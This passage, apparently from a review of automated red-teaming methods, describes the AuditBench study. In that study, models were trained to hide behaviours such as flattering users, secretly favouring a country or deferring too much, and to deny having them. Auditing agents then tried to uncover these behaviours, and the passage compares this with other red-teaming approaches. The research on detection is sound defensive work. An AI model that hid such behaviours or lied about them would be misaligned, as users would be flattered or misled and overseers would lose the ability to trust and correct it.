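Auditing agents work more like human investigators and hold whole conversations with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then talked to each model, formed theories and made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0% with the agent's best tool, which uses another language model to produce many varied prompts at once.

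Each run ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, so the runs with the best tool may also have involved many more queries to the target. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. The study didn't compare the agents with human testers or a GP. Some of the behaviours also showed up in ordinary replies, so the study doesn't measure how well agents find rare failures.

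Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their agent the results of Petri, an auditing program that turns short descriptions of scenarios into full conversations. The success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. The agent identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but it identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without Petri. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so this is another case where people's choices limit what an automated search finds.

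### Which approach suits which test?

| Approach | What it learns from | Effort in published tests | Are the tests readable? | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space Bayesian optimisation | One score per decoded input | Hundreds of queries on molecules, plus training the VAE | Not always | Poor fit |
| Pool-based search (Lee and colleagues) | One score per message | Up to 20,000 queries | Yes | Can choose the opening message |
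| Human testers (Ganguli and colleagues) | The replies | 38,961 conversations | Yes | Good fit |
| Investigator (Li and colleagues) | Probability of the wanted reply | A million replies for training, then 25 prompts per goal | Mostly | Single prompts only |
| Adaptive instructions (Zymet and colleagues) | Pass or fail | 10,000 tests | Mostly | Single prompts only |
| Auditing agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | The whole conversation | 25,000 tokens of the agent's own text per run | Yes | Good fit |

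These figures don't rank the approaches, because the studies had different targets and counted different things as failures. They suggest that surrogates and language-model testers work better together than separately. The language model writes fluent tests, which a VAE's decoder may not, and the surrogate uses thousands of earlier results to choose the next test. Zymet and colleagues' method and *ProEval*'s question writer both combine the two in this way, and in most comparisons both found more failures than the same language model did without guidance.

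Readable tests matter because developers have to understand a failure before they can fix it. An auditing agent also describes the suspected behaviour. A latent-space search returns a list of inputs and scores, and somebody still has to work out what the failures have in common.

Latent codes work poorly for long conversations. If a test has ten messages and each has a code of 20 numbers, the whole conversation needs 200 numbers, which is already a lot for a standard GP. A bigger problem is that the code fixes all ten messages before the target has answered the first. If the target replies with a question, the second message may make no sense. Tests of agents that browse the web or edit files are harder still, because what the target sees next also depends on what it has just done.

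A surrogate could instead choose the scenario and leave the conversation to a language model. Petri ran all 106 of its starting scenarios on every target in Sheshadri and colleagues' study. With a list of 10,000, a GP could use embeddings of the scenarios to decide which to run next. Each run requires many calls to the target and produces a long transcript for the judge to read, so skipping a scenario would save far more than skipping a single chatbot query.
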